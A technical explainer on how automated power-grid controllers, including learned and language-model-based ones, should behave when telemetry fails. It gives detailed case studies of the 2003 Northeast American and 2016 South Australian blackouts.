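# How automated power grid control should act when its measurements fail

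## How a grid is measured and controlled, and how its measurements fail

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, transmission lines, substations and local wires that delivers electricity to its users. Batteries now store some of that electricity, but supply and demand still have to match at every instant, and automatic controllers do most of the matching. They respond to measurements by adjusting power plants, switching equipment in and out, and disconnecting whatever is in danger. When those measurements are missing, stop updating or are wrong, the controller will still do something, so engineers have to decide beforehand what it should do. That decision is becoming harder as companies add learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from machine learning, including agents built on language models.

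Bad measurements are only one cause of blackouts. Of three much-studied blackouts, only the 2003 one in northeastern North America was mainly a failure of monitoring. The 2016 blackout in South Australia and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had other main causes, although gaps in operators' knowledge contributed to both.

### Frequency, voltage, reactive power and inertia

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, measured in hertz. It is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. On a grid of spinning generators, frequency follows their speed, so it falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. In most of the United States, automatic equipment starts load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid, at 59.5 hertz, a drop of less than 1%. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia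 and the Power Grid*, compare this to a speeding ticket for driving at 60.5 miles per hour in a 60 zone.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. North American homes receive 120 and 240 volts, while the main transmission lines run at 230,000 volts or more because high voltage wastes less energy as heat. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, but voltage varies by location and can be too low around one city while it is too high around another. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that low voltage damages motors and can lead to collapse, while high voltage can overcome insulation and cause arcs.

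Local voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. On a 60-hertz grid, an air conditioner's motor takes in energy for its magnetic field and gives it back 120 times a second. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies it, such as a capacitor bank, raises the voltage. Operators switch in a shunt reactor, which absorbs reactive power, when voltage is too high. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, especially on heavily loaded lines, so the equipment used to correct a voltage problem has to be near it. The controller also needs a voltage reading from that location.

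Inertia is the energy stored in spinning machines, which slows any change in frequency. A 1,000-megawatt generator stores enough to run an average American household for more than a month, though the grid can draw on it for only a few seconds. Denholm and colleagues describe a case in which 30 such generators serve 30,000 megawatts of demand and one fails. Demand stays the same, so the other 29 each supply about 34 megawatts more from their rotational energy, which slows them down. Frequency falls by about 0.26 hertz per second (the rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF) and reaches 59.5 hertz in roughly two seconds, so the grid has to add power before then.

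Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronics that do not inherently supply inertia. Denholm and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem, because inverters can respond to a fall in frequency many times faster than a steam valve can, and a grid that responds quickly needs less inertia. The argument is sound, but relying on inverters makes measurement more important. Most inverters have to measure the frequency accurately to respond correctly, while a spinning rotor releases its energy without any sensor.

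### From a substation sensor to an alarm

Sensors in substations measure quantities such as the power flowing on a 345,000-volt line. They send their readings to a remote terminal unit, a small computer that also records whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A master station at the control centre polls these units at intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The measurements and switch positions it receives are called telemetry. The system that collects them and carries commands back to the equipment is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Neighbouring control centres also exchange readings, typically every two to four seconds.

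Telemetry covers only part of a grid, and its readings never agree perfectly. A state estimator is software that fits a model of the grid to these readings to produce one consistent estimate of voltages and flows, including those on lines without a meter. It also needs a correct map of which lines are in service, which other software builds from the switch positions. A grid is observable when the available measurements are enough to determine its state. If too many readings from one area are lost, the estimator can no longer determine that area's state.

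The estimator's output feeds contingency analysis, software that checks whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or plant, a standard called N-1. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, operators who had lost a line or plant had at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure against the next loss. The Midwest's grid coordinator, MISO, normally ran its estimator every five minutes that year and its contingency analysis less often. Intervals of a minute or more are still common.

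The operator usually notices an alarm first. A status alarm sounds when a breaker changes position, and a limit alarm sounds when a reading crosses a preset value. Control rooms run SCADA, the estimator, contingency analysis and alarms together as an energy management system, or EMS. The reading from the line may be a few seconds old on the operator's screen and several minutes old in the latest contingency analysis. In the example of the failed generator, customers would start losing power after two seconds.

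A phasor measurement unit, or PMU, shortens the delay at the sensor by taking voltage and current readings many times a second, commonly 30 or 60 in North America. It stamps each reading with the time from a satellite clock, so PMUs hundreds of kilometres apart can show the state of the grid at a single moment, whereas SCADA polling mixes readings from slightly different moments. PMUs also directly measure the angle between the voltages at two places, which indicates how much stress the lines between them are under. But a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by about 22 degrees on a 60-hertz grid.

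### The layers of automatic control

Several kinds of controller act on a disturbance, each at its own speed.

| Layer | Typical time to act | Readings it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Tens of milliseconds for a short circuit | Mostly current and voltage at the relay's own location |
| Inverters | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Voltage and frequency at their own terminals |
| Governors on turbines | Seconds | The speed of their own shaft |
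| Load-frequency control | A new command every few seconds | Telemetry: frequency and flows to neighbouring areas |
| Operators | Minutes | Telemetry, the estimator, alarms, telephone calls |

A protection relay disconnects equipment within a fraction of a second when readings cross a limit. This protects the equipment but sometimes harms the grid, because the remaining generators must make up for each one a relay disconnects. Ride-through, a generator's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, depends heavily on where engineers have set those limits. Governors open or close the valves that feed a turbine, which stops a fall in frequency but doesn't fully reverse it. Load-frequency control, which North Americans call automatic generation control, then adjusts power plants until frequency and cross-border flows return to schedule.

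The right-hand column of the table matters most when telemetry fails. Relays, inverters and governors keep working because they have their own sensors. Load-frequency control and the operators lose much of the data they rely on, as do most learned controllers.

Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan has had trained models in regular service for voltage and reactive power control since May 2023 (Fukuzawa, 2026, *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control*). Engineers calculated the best equipment settings for a year of historical grid data and trained the models on the results. The models now produce settings from real-time data to assist the operators. A single year of records probably contains few hours of failed telemetry, so models trained this way have had little chance to learn what to do when telemetry fails.

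Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, has been adopted more slowly. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors at New England's grid operator, called its use in actual operations "underexplored". By June 2026 a utility in eastern China was running a pilot in one county, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). Sandia, a US national laboratory, has tested learned voltage control on real inverters connected to a simulated grid. One of the researchers told Sandia Lab News that testing on hardware was worthwhile because simulations capture a grid's dynamics but not the communication problems that appear when software exchanges data with real equipment.

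Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), agents run simulations for transmission operators under human oversight and do not control equipment. *A-CPES* (2026) proposes a framework for agents to take over work that has never been automated, such as turning a calculated solution into a sequence of switching orders. It reports that operators do not know which parts to hand over or where a human should take back control. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, finds that new failure modes appear wherever such agents connect to critical grid functions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. For now, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator,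 presents machine learning as decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) still describes human operators as the backbone of grid control.

### Seven ways for measurements to fail

The failures differ mainly in how easily a controller can detect them.

- Missing data. Readings stop arriving, and the gap is plain to see. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*, from the body that sets North American reliability standards, cites 521 voluntarily reported events between October 2013 and April 2019 in which control rooms lost functions of their energy management systems, or nearly eight a month. Some operators keep a second route open. PJM's *EMS Telemetry Protective Measures* (2024) describes a plain file transfer that can replace SCADA links between control centres and that works independently of most of the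 network.

- Late data. Readings arrive, but they describe a grid that has since changed. In 2003 some North American companies reported line outages to a shared exchange immediately and others once a day, since no rule set a deadline. A time stamp exposes the delay, provided the controller checks it.

- Frozen measurements. A reading has stopped updating but still looks valid. When computers failed in an Ohio control room in 2003, the paper charts kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last good value. Software can look for readings that never vary, but some quantities really do hold steady for a while.

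- Plausible but false readings. A voltage sensor drifts and reports 2% above normal when the true figure is 6%. The number is fresh, correctly stamped and within limits, so only a comparison with other readings can expose it. A controller that depends on that one sensor will leave the voltage too high.

- A wrong model of which lines are connected. Every reading may be correct and the picture still false. In 2003 MISO's estimator counted a line in Indiana as in service when it was out, and its results fell outside the acceptable error. This failure is awkward to diagnose, because good readings that contradict a wrong map look like bad readings.

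- Equipment that nobody ever measured. Many rooftop solar panels send no telemetry, and a control room sees their output only as lower demand. If a disturbance disconnects them, demand appears to jump for no reason. No check on data quality will catch this, because no data exist.

- Good data that never reaches the person. MISO received signals in 2003 that breakers had opened in Ohio, but an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and the staff missed them. The measurement system worked up to the last step.

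These failures also combine. A control room that loses telemetry from one area may fill the gap with old values, so every program that later uses the data receives frozen measurements instead of missing ones.

### What a controller can do instead

A controller's fallback is the behaviour that engineers set for when it can no longer receive or trust its measurements. The controller can respond in six ways, and a design may use several of them in turn.

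A controller whose measurements fail can hold its last output, leaving plants and equipment where the last good reading put them. This works while the grid stays roughly the same, which may be many minutes on a calm afternoon but less than a second during a cascading failure. Or the controller can switch to a setting that engineers chose in advance as safe, such as a fixed level of voltage support. How safe that setting is depends on how well they predicted the conditions in which the controller would need it.

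Relying on local readings keeps the controller responsive. A battery that has lost its link to the control centre can still measure frequency at its own terminals and react to it, as a governor always does. But local control isn't coordinated, so neighbouring devices that each correct their own voltage may work against one another. A controller can also restrict itself to a few safe actions. It might still switch in a capacitor bank, which it can switch out again a minute later, but not open a transmission line. Somebody has to work out which actions are safe when the state of the grid is uncertain, and the answer can change with the season or the hour.

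The remaining responses are to stop or to hand over to a human operator. When a controller stops sending commands, some equipment keeps the last command, some returns to a default and some disconnects. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) supports greater autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. An operator can realistically take over in time from a controller that sets voltages every few minutes, but not in the two seconds between a generator failing and the first load shedding. Controls that must act that fast need a fallback that works without a person.

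*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper about automated operations in general, proposes that a system should gain autonomy only when each of its safety properties has a measurable signal, a preset action and a named person to escalate to. This is a sensible rule, but in grid control the signal itself may have failed.

A lift can stop safely between floors, but a grid has no state in which doing nothing is safe, because customers go on drawing power whatever the controller does. The effects of stopping a controller depend on what it was doing and how much of the grid it controlled. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of the 2003 blackout, lost its automatic generation control twice that afternoon, for about a quarter of an hour each time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this had no apparent effect on the blackout. FirstEnergy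 was a small part of a very large interconnection, whose other generators were still holding the frequency.

A controller in charge of a large share of a small grid has no such cushion. If its fallback is to disconnect the plants it manages, using that fallback suddenly removes their generation from the grid. In the 30,000-megawatt example, Denholm and colleagues calculate that load shedding begins more than six seconds after a loss of 500 megawatts, but about one second after a loss of 2,000 megawatts. A thousand two-megawatt solar plants, all set to disconnect when the same control signal stops, would together cause the larger loss, even if that setting looked cautious when engineers tested it on a single plant.

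## The 2003 Northeast blackout: control rooms that did not know their tools had failed

The blackout began in northern Ohio on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 and cut off power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for up to four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006).

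The trouble began when three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, meaning that relays disconnected them. The blackout became unstoppable an hour after the first of these trips. FirstEnergy's operators and MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy and its neighbours, could have used that hour to respond, but neither did, largely because monitoring tools in both control rooms had failed.

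### Two failures in parallel

The table follows the reconstruction by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | MISO | FirstEnergy's control room | Lines and plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | State estimator's error is too large | | |
| 13:07 | Tools work again, but the automatic trigger stays off | | |
| 13:31 | | | Eastlake 5 power plant trips |
| 14:02 | | | Stuart-Atlanta line trips |
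| 14:14 | | Last valid alarm | |
| About 14:40 | Trigger back on, but the estimator cannot solve | Main server fails | |
| 14:54 | | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | | Harding-Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:08 | | Main server restarts, alarms still dead | |
| 15:32 | | | Hanna-Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works when run by hand | An operator reports that nothing is updating | Star-South Canton line trips for good |
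| 16:04 | Tools fully automatic again | | |
| 16:06 | | | Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |

MISO's trouble began with the Indiana line. Nobody had yet connected the line's status signal to the estimator, so it was wrongly marked as in service. An analyst corrected the status by hand, and by 13:07 he had good results from both the estimator and the contingency analysis. While looking for the error, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

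Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but by then a tree had knocked out Stuart-Atlanta, a line in southern Ohio overseen by PJM, the neighbouring coordinator. MISO's estimator had no automatic link to this line's status either, so it still modelled the line as in service. An engineer suspected Stuart-Atlanta at 15:09, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the estimator solve, until MISO telephoned PJM and learned that the line was out.

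Simulations showed that losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss mattered only because MISO's software couldn't reconcile accurate measurements with an incorrect model of the grid, which left the whole region without a solution. MISO also had a second tool, which monitored key groups of lines, but it took its outage data from the shared exchange that had no reporting deadline. With current data, it would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the reliability body NERC. Hanna-Juniper tripped 22 minutes later. Both of MISO's tools depended on someone reporting line outages promptly, so they were not independent checks.

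FirstEnergy's failure began in its alarm program. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the error as a race condition: two processes gained write access to the same data at the same time and corrupted it, which sent the program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy, which made the software, said the program had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. Its engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault and could reproduce the crash only by adding delays to slow the system down.

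Unprocessed events then piled up. Some remote consoles stopped between 14:20 and 14:25, and the main server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over as designed, but it also took on the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh.

The computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's support staff at each failure, but the staff did not tell the operators. The support staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. These included the alarm program, but it was still producing no alarms, and nobody asked the control room whether any had arrived. At 15:42 an operator told the support staff that something was wrong. They discussed a full restart, which fixed the fault the next morning. The operators refused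 because the grid already looked precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

### Valid data and ignored telephone calls

SCADA generally kept collecting valid measurements and switch positions from FirstEnergy's grid, and it sent them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. GE Energy (2004) cited operators' continued access to accurate information when it rejected claims that its software had caused the blackout. Operators did have that access, but they had to search by hand through a large number of screens, some of them very slow. The room had no map board to show at a glance which lines were out, and operators had no reason to search because no alarm had sounded.

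Other people warned FirstEnergy's operators that something was wrong. AEP called at 14:32 to say that Star-South Canton, a line it shared with FirstEnergy, had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19, with confirmation from a relay at the site, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. From 15:35 the calls came faster. The Perry nuclear plant and another power plant reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked what had happened. An operator concluded that the fault must be in the local wires or was "somebody else's problem".

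The operators were comparing scattered reports with a screen that had always been their best source. The screen was wrong, but they had no reason to suspect it. Some of the reports were also wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the Eastlake-Juniper line, but it had actually seen one on Hanna-Juniper. The operator could see power flowing on Eastlake-Juniper, so the warning looked false even though it was broadly correct. AEP itself had decided at 15:20 to treat its evidence from Star-South Canton as a "fluke".

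FirstEnergy's operators did not compare a caller's account with the actual breaker positions until about 15:45, more than 90 minutes after the last alarm, when AEP reported that the Star-South Canton line was out for good. They could have made that check at any time that afternoon.

### The rescue that nobody attempted

By about 15:46, when the companies began to understand the danger, the only remaining remedy was to disconnect customers. The lost lines could not safely return to service while trees stood beneath them, and rescheduling power plants would not have relieved the overloads. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of its total demand. Nobody tried to do this, and the investigators thought it might already have been too late.

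AEP had asked PJM to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power trades across the region, a request far larger than usual. Such cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the investigators calculated that this one would have had little effect because most of the power on the overloaded line was serving local customers.

The figure of 1,500 megawatts comes from a simulation of conditions just before Sammis-Star tripped. Cutting that much load would have raised the voltage at the line's Star end from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, and lowered its current from 120% of its rating to 101%. NERC put the required cut at 2,000 megawatts after the loss of Star-South Canton at 15:41, rising to 2,500 after a substation failure at 15:59. Both investigations found that delay increased the cut needed. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its emergency plan assumed that staff would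 drive out to switch off groups of customers in rotation.

### How relays read heavy load as a short circuit

A short circuit makes current rise and voltage fall. The usual relay on a transmission line therefore divides one by the other, Z = V/I, and trips the line when the result, called the apparent impedance, drops into a preset range. The relay has three such ranges, or zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips it at once.
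- Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, after a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup in case equipment further away fails to clear a fault, and waits one to two seconds.

A distant fault lowers Z less than a near one does, so zone 3 has to respond to values closer to those of an ordinary heavy load. On 14 August, current on Sammis-Star was at 120% of the line's rating and voltage was at 90.8% of normal, so Z had fallen to 0.908/1.2, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. That was low enough to trigger zone 3, and the relay disconnected the line at 16:05:57, although there was no short circuit. The measurements were accurate and the relay worked as its engineers had set it, but its rule for identifying faults from them was wrong for the conditions.

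Another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way in the next five minutes, each pushing its load onto the remaining lines. The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. An overloaded line heats up slowly. One smaller Ohio line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. If the relays had not tripped the lines, the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to disconnect customers.

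The last strong links into Michigan and northern Ohio broke at 16:10:38, and power surged the other way around Lake Erie to reach Detroit and Cleveland. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts. Seven seconds later, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation of its own. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

Other automatic equipment also acted on misleading signals. A scheme in New Brunswick was designed to disconnect 380 megawatts of generation if a particular line to New England failed, but the surge triggered it while the line was intact. Some generators had relays that disconnected them when voltage fell to 90%, though the investigators saw little need to set that limit above 80%. Many generators also shut down before load shedding could restore the balance, which made the load shedding less effective.

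The relays also helped. Those on long lines split the grid early and shielded Pennsylvania and the areas to the south and west. The generators that tripped were mostly undamaged and ready to restart. Making every relay slower to act would have exposed equipment to real faults.

### What a controller can learn from the two control rooms

FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had happened. NERC pointed out that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed during the 90 minutes the alarm system was silent, so the silence was abnormal. If 40 alarms normally arrive at random intervals over 90 minutes, the chance that any given ten minutes contains none is about 1%. Real alarms arrive in bunches, so a practical limit on silence would have to be longer than ten minutes, but it could still be far shorter than 90. A controller can run the same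 test on any input that normally varies.

The monitoring system also needs to be monitored. FirstEnergy's automatic pages and start-up diagnostics worked, but they tested whether computers and programs were running, not whether a tripped line would produce an alarm. The surest way to test that is to feed in an artificial event and check that an alarm comes out. The result also has to reach the operators or, where a learned controller relies on the alarms, both the controller and its supervisors. A backup that inherits the state of the failed program, as FirstEnergy's did, protects against broken hardware but not against a fault carried over in that state.

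Telephone calls pose a harder problem, because some of them were wrong. A controller that accepted every outside report would be easy to mislead, but rejecting every report that conflicted with its own picture of the grid would have repeated FirstEnergy's mistake. When a report conflicts with that picture, a controller could reasonably lower its confidence in the picture and check the raw data. At 14:32, that check would have found no record of Star-South Canton's breakers opening and closing, although AEP had seen them do so. The missing record would have pointed to the fault in FirstEnergy's own tools half an hour before the first of the three lines tripped for good.

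### Whether an automatic controller would have done better

The case favours automation for detection. An automatic controller reading breaker positions and flows directly from SCADA would probably have detected the loss of Harding-Chamberlin within seconds of 15:05. A contingency analysis would have shown that the grid could no longer survive the loss of Hanna-Juniper or of the Perry nuclear plant. FirstEnergy had software for this analysis, but its staff ran it by hand because the automatic version had caused problems since 1995. The software was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it.

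That advantage depends on how the controller is connected. If it took its inputs from the alarm program, it would have received no alarms, just like the operators. If it ran on the two failed servers, it would have stopped, as FirstEnergy's load-frequency control did. If it relied on an estimator like MISO's, it would have had no valid solution for most of the afternoon.

An automated controller would also have been wrong about some things that no sensor recorded. The Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 44% of its rating because it touched a tree, and the telemetry did not include tree heights. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis-Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A controller using FirstEnergy's rating would have accepted a flow of 1,200, while one using the lower rating would have treated the same reading as an emergency.

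Acting on the problem would have been harder than detecting it. A controller would have had to cut power to a large part of two cities based on a calculation, before any line had exceeded its normal rating. If the calculation had used a wrong map of the grid, the controller would itself have caused a blackout. Operators can have good reasons to hesitate, and a designer who gives a controller this authority has to decide how much confirmation it needs before acting.

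Under-voltage load shedding, a much simpler form of automation, might have worked better. It disconnects preselected blocks of customers when local voltage stays below a limit, typically around 89% to 92% of normal, for several seconds, and it needs no estimator or alarm program. FirstEnergy had no such scheme around Cleveland and Akron, and NERC judged it highly probable that one would have confined the outage to that area. This is the strongest evidence for automation in this case, though it rests on simulation. The scheme also depends on low voltage being the right sign of trouble, and local readings can mislead, as they did with the zone 3 relays.

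The blackout offers little evidence about how a controller should act when its telemetry is false or missing, because FirstEnergy's telemetry was largely sound and the failure was in the software between the data and the operators. It provides no direct evidence about learned controllers, and it does not show how often silent failures happen without harm. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one operator told investigators that another failure did not surprise him. Operators had an hour to act in 2003 partly because they were on a large interconnection whose frequency held steady until the final minutes.

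The software was only partly to blame, even though this was the only one of the three cases that was mainly a failure of monitoring. NERC treated inadequate tree trimming, FirstEnergy's lack of awareness and MISO's weak support each as a necessary cause. It traced all of them to decisions by people and organisations, including the decision to run an alarm system that could fail without alerting anyone.

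### The recommendations of 2004 and what became of them

NERC approved 14 recommendations in February 2004, and the Task Force issued 46 in April. On monitoring, NERC told FirstEnergy to run a full contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes, give operators an overview of the grid, and write a procedure for support staff to report lost functions and test repairs. It told MISO to finish connecting line status to its estimator. Both had to finish by 30 June 2004. The Task Force recommended that independent experts test and certify control-room software every year.

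The software fault was easier to fix. The Register reported that GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities, and CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* adds that FirstEnergy installed the fixes and brought forward its plan to replace the system. The patch removed one error, but protection against the next still depends on somebody noticing when alarms stop.

NERC proposed that a zone 3 relay should not trip a line carrying up to 150% of its emergency current rating with voltage at 85% of normal. That corresponds to an apparent impedance of 0.85/1.5, or about 57% of the value at normal voltage and full emergency rating. Sammis-Star's apparent impedance was at about 76% of that value when the line tripped, so a relay that met the proposed limit would very probably have left it connected. Engineers had reviewed almost 11,000 line ends by July 2005, and NERC then extended the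 work to other kinds of relay and to lower voltages, with repairs due by mid-2008. The Task Force reported that NERC was also drafting a permanent standard by 2006.

NERC required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. It asked every region to study under-voltage load shedding, but did not require anyone to install it. The Task Force wanted legal protection for operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines, since fear of blame could make them wait.

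Changes to training and operating practice took longer. NERC asked that each operator get five days of emergency training a year. The Task Force added that operators and computer staff should learn to recognise abnormal behaviour in their automatic systems, but two years later the training standard was still unfinished. Common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions were also unfinished, and coordinators were only beginning to try them out in the summer of 2006. Some coordinators objected that simple labels hid details they needed to decide what to do.

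Reliability standards were voluntary in 2003, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2004) counted seven violations of them in the blackout. Congress changed the law in 2005 to make standards enforceable. A year later, as the Task Force disbanded, the U.S. Department of Energy reported that NERC was submitting 118 standards for approval.

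## The 2016 South Australia blackout: unknown settings and low inertia

All of South Australia, about 850,000 customers, lost power during a storm on 28 September 2016. Only about seven seconds passed between the first wind farms cutting their output and the blackout, whereas operators in Ohio had an hour to respond in 2003. The main cause was a protective setting in wind turbines. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid across eastern and southern Australia, didn't know the setting existed.

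### Six voltage dips in a minute and a half

Just before the blackout, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts, according to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). Wind farms supplied 883 megawatts, gas plants 330, and imports from neighbouring Victoria 613. Most of the imports came through the Heywood interconnector, a pair of 275,000-volt lines. Two tornadoes, with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres per hour, damaged transmission lines about 170 kilometres apart, causing short circuits. Each short circuit lowered the voltage across the region for about a tenth of a second, until relays disconnected the line.

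Times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, half an hour ahead of local time. Voltages are for Davenport, a substation in the north of the state.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Fault on a local line in Adelaide, which reconnects | Voltage dips to 85% of normal |
| 16:17:33 | Brinkworth-Templers West line trips for good | Dips to 60% |
| 16:17:59 | Davenport-Belalie line trips and reconnects | Dips to 40% |
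| 16:18:08 | Davenport-Belalie line trips for good | Dips to 40%; five wind farms start to cut output, by about 200 MW in all |
| 16:18:13 | Davenport-Mt Lock line trips | Dips to 40% |
| 16:18:14 | The same line reconnects onto the fault and trips for good | Dips to 40% |
| 16:18:15.1 | Four more wind farms drop to zero | About 260 MW lost, making 456 MW in total |
| 16:18:15.4 | Flow on Heywood reaches about 890 MW | Voltage falls quickly across the state |
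| 16:18:15.8 | A relay trips Heywood | South Australia is on its own |
| 16:18:16.3 | Gas units at Torrens Island disconnect | Blackout |

Eight of the nine wind farms cut their output because of a limit on repeated ride-throughs. When voltage at a turbine falls below 80% to 90% of normal, depending on the model, its controller switches to ride-through mode and counts how often this happens. Five farms had a limit of two ride-throughs in two minutes, and their turbines began to disconnect or reduce output on the third. Three others had a limit of five and stopped on the sixth. Waterloo wind farm also went through six ride-throughs, but its limit was ten and it stayed connected.

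The ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no such limit. Its turbines cut their output to zero during each dip and recovered too slowly afterwards. The remaining farms rode through the last dip normally, which briefly reduced output by another 42 megawatts.

The Heywood link automatically made up for the lost wind power, and the extra flow pulled its two ends out of step. The flow on such a link depends on the angle between the voltages at its two ends, and it peaks when that angle reaches 90 degrees. Beyond that point voltage collapses and the two grids lose synchronism, so a relay has to separate them before they damage equipment. This relay divided voltage by current, as the zone 3 relays did in 2003, but it detected the danger correctly. The lines were carrying about 1,060 megavolt-amperes and could have carried about 1,500 for 15 minutes, so they were not close to overheating.

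### Why the operator did not know

AEMO's real-time tools showed that the grid met the N-1 standard, but they could not show the ride-through limits because none of AEMO's models of the affected wind farms included them. Anyone who wants to connect a generator must give AEMO a computer model of it, which AEMO uses to simulate severe faults. Without the limits, the simulated turbines would have survived any number of voltage dips.

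Physical testing had not revealed the limit either. Deliberately short-circuiting a live grid is dangerous, so AEMO normally checks a model against records of real faults, and nobody had reported a wind farm disconnecting because of repeated faults. Manufacturers in Europe do test single turbines with artificial faults, but AEMO understood that they had never applied several in quick succession. The performance standards for wind farms did not specify how many voltage dips a turbine must survive.

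The limit gave turbines time to recover, because each ride-through strains the drive train and heats the resistors that absorb surplus energy. A farm that had reached its limit produced the same power and voltage readings as one that had not ridden through any dips. Even with perfect telemetry, a controller using AEMO's models would therefore have predicted that every farm would survive the next dip.

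The measurements had some faults, though none caused the blackout. At North Brown Hill wind farm, current sensors had reversed polarity, so equipment that was supplying reactive power appeared to be absorbing it. SCADA collected readings every four seconds, too slowly to follow the collapse. The amount of wind power lost took months to establish. AEMO's first report put it at 315 megawatts, and by October the figure was 445, according to a minister's statement in South Australian Hansard (2016). Data from high-speed recorders at the wind farms eventually gave the final figure of 456.

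AEMO reran its simulation of the afternoon without the wind farms' sustained loss of output. In this simulation, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when AEMO removed a fourth damaged line and another 200 megawatts of wind power. This is good evidence that the limits were decisive, although it comes from models that AEMO had to correct after the blackout.

### How quickly the frequency fell

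The separation left South Australia short of about 900 megawatts, roughly half its demand. The size of the deficit and the grid's inertia determine how fast frequency then changes:

RoCoF = (power deficit × nominal frequency) / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy. South Australia's gas units stored about 3,000 megawatt-seconds, which means that a fall of half a hertz released about 60. A deficit of 900 megawatts uses that up in a fifteenth of a second. The formula gives the same answer:

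(900 × 50) / (2 × 3,000) = 7.5 hertz per second

AEMO reported that the frequency fell at about 6 hertz per second. It also gave a slightly larger deficit of 966 megawatts, for which the formula gives about 8 hertz per second. The formula leaves out the energy stored in customers' motors and any fall in demand, which probably explains much of the difference.

Load shedding in South Australia starts when frequency falls below 49 hertz and is meant to disconnect every available block of customers by the time it reaches 47.5 hertz. Below 47 hertz, generators no longer have to stay connected. Each block takes 150 to 250 milliseconds to disconnect, because a relay has to measure the frequency and a breaker has to open.

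| Rate of fall | Time from 49 to 47 hertz | Further fall before a block disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hertz per second | 0.67 seconds | 0.45 to 0.75 hertz |
| 6 hertz per second | 0.33 seconds | 0.9 to 1.5 hertz |
| 7.5 hertz per second | 0.27 seconds | 1.1 to 1.9 hertz |

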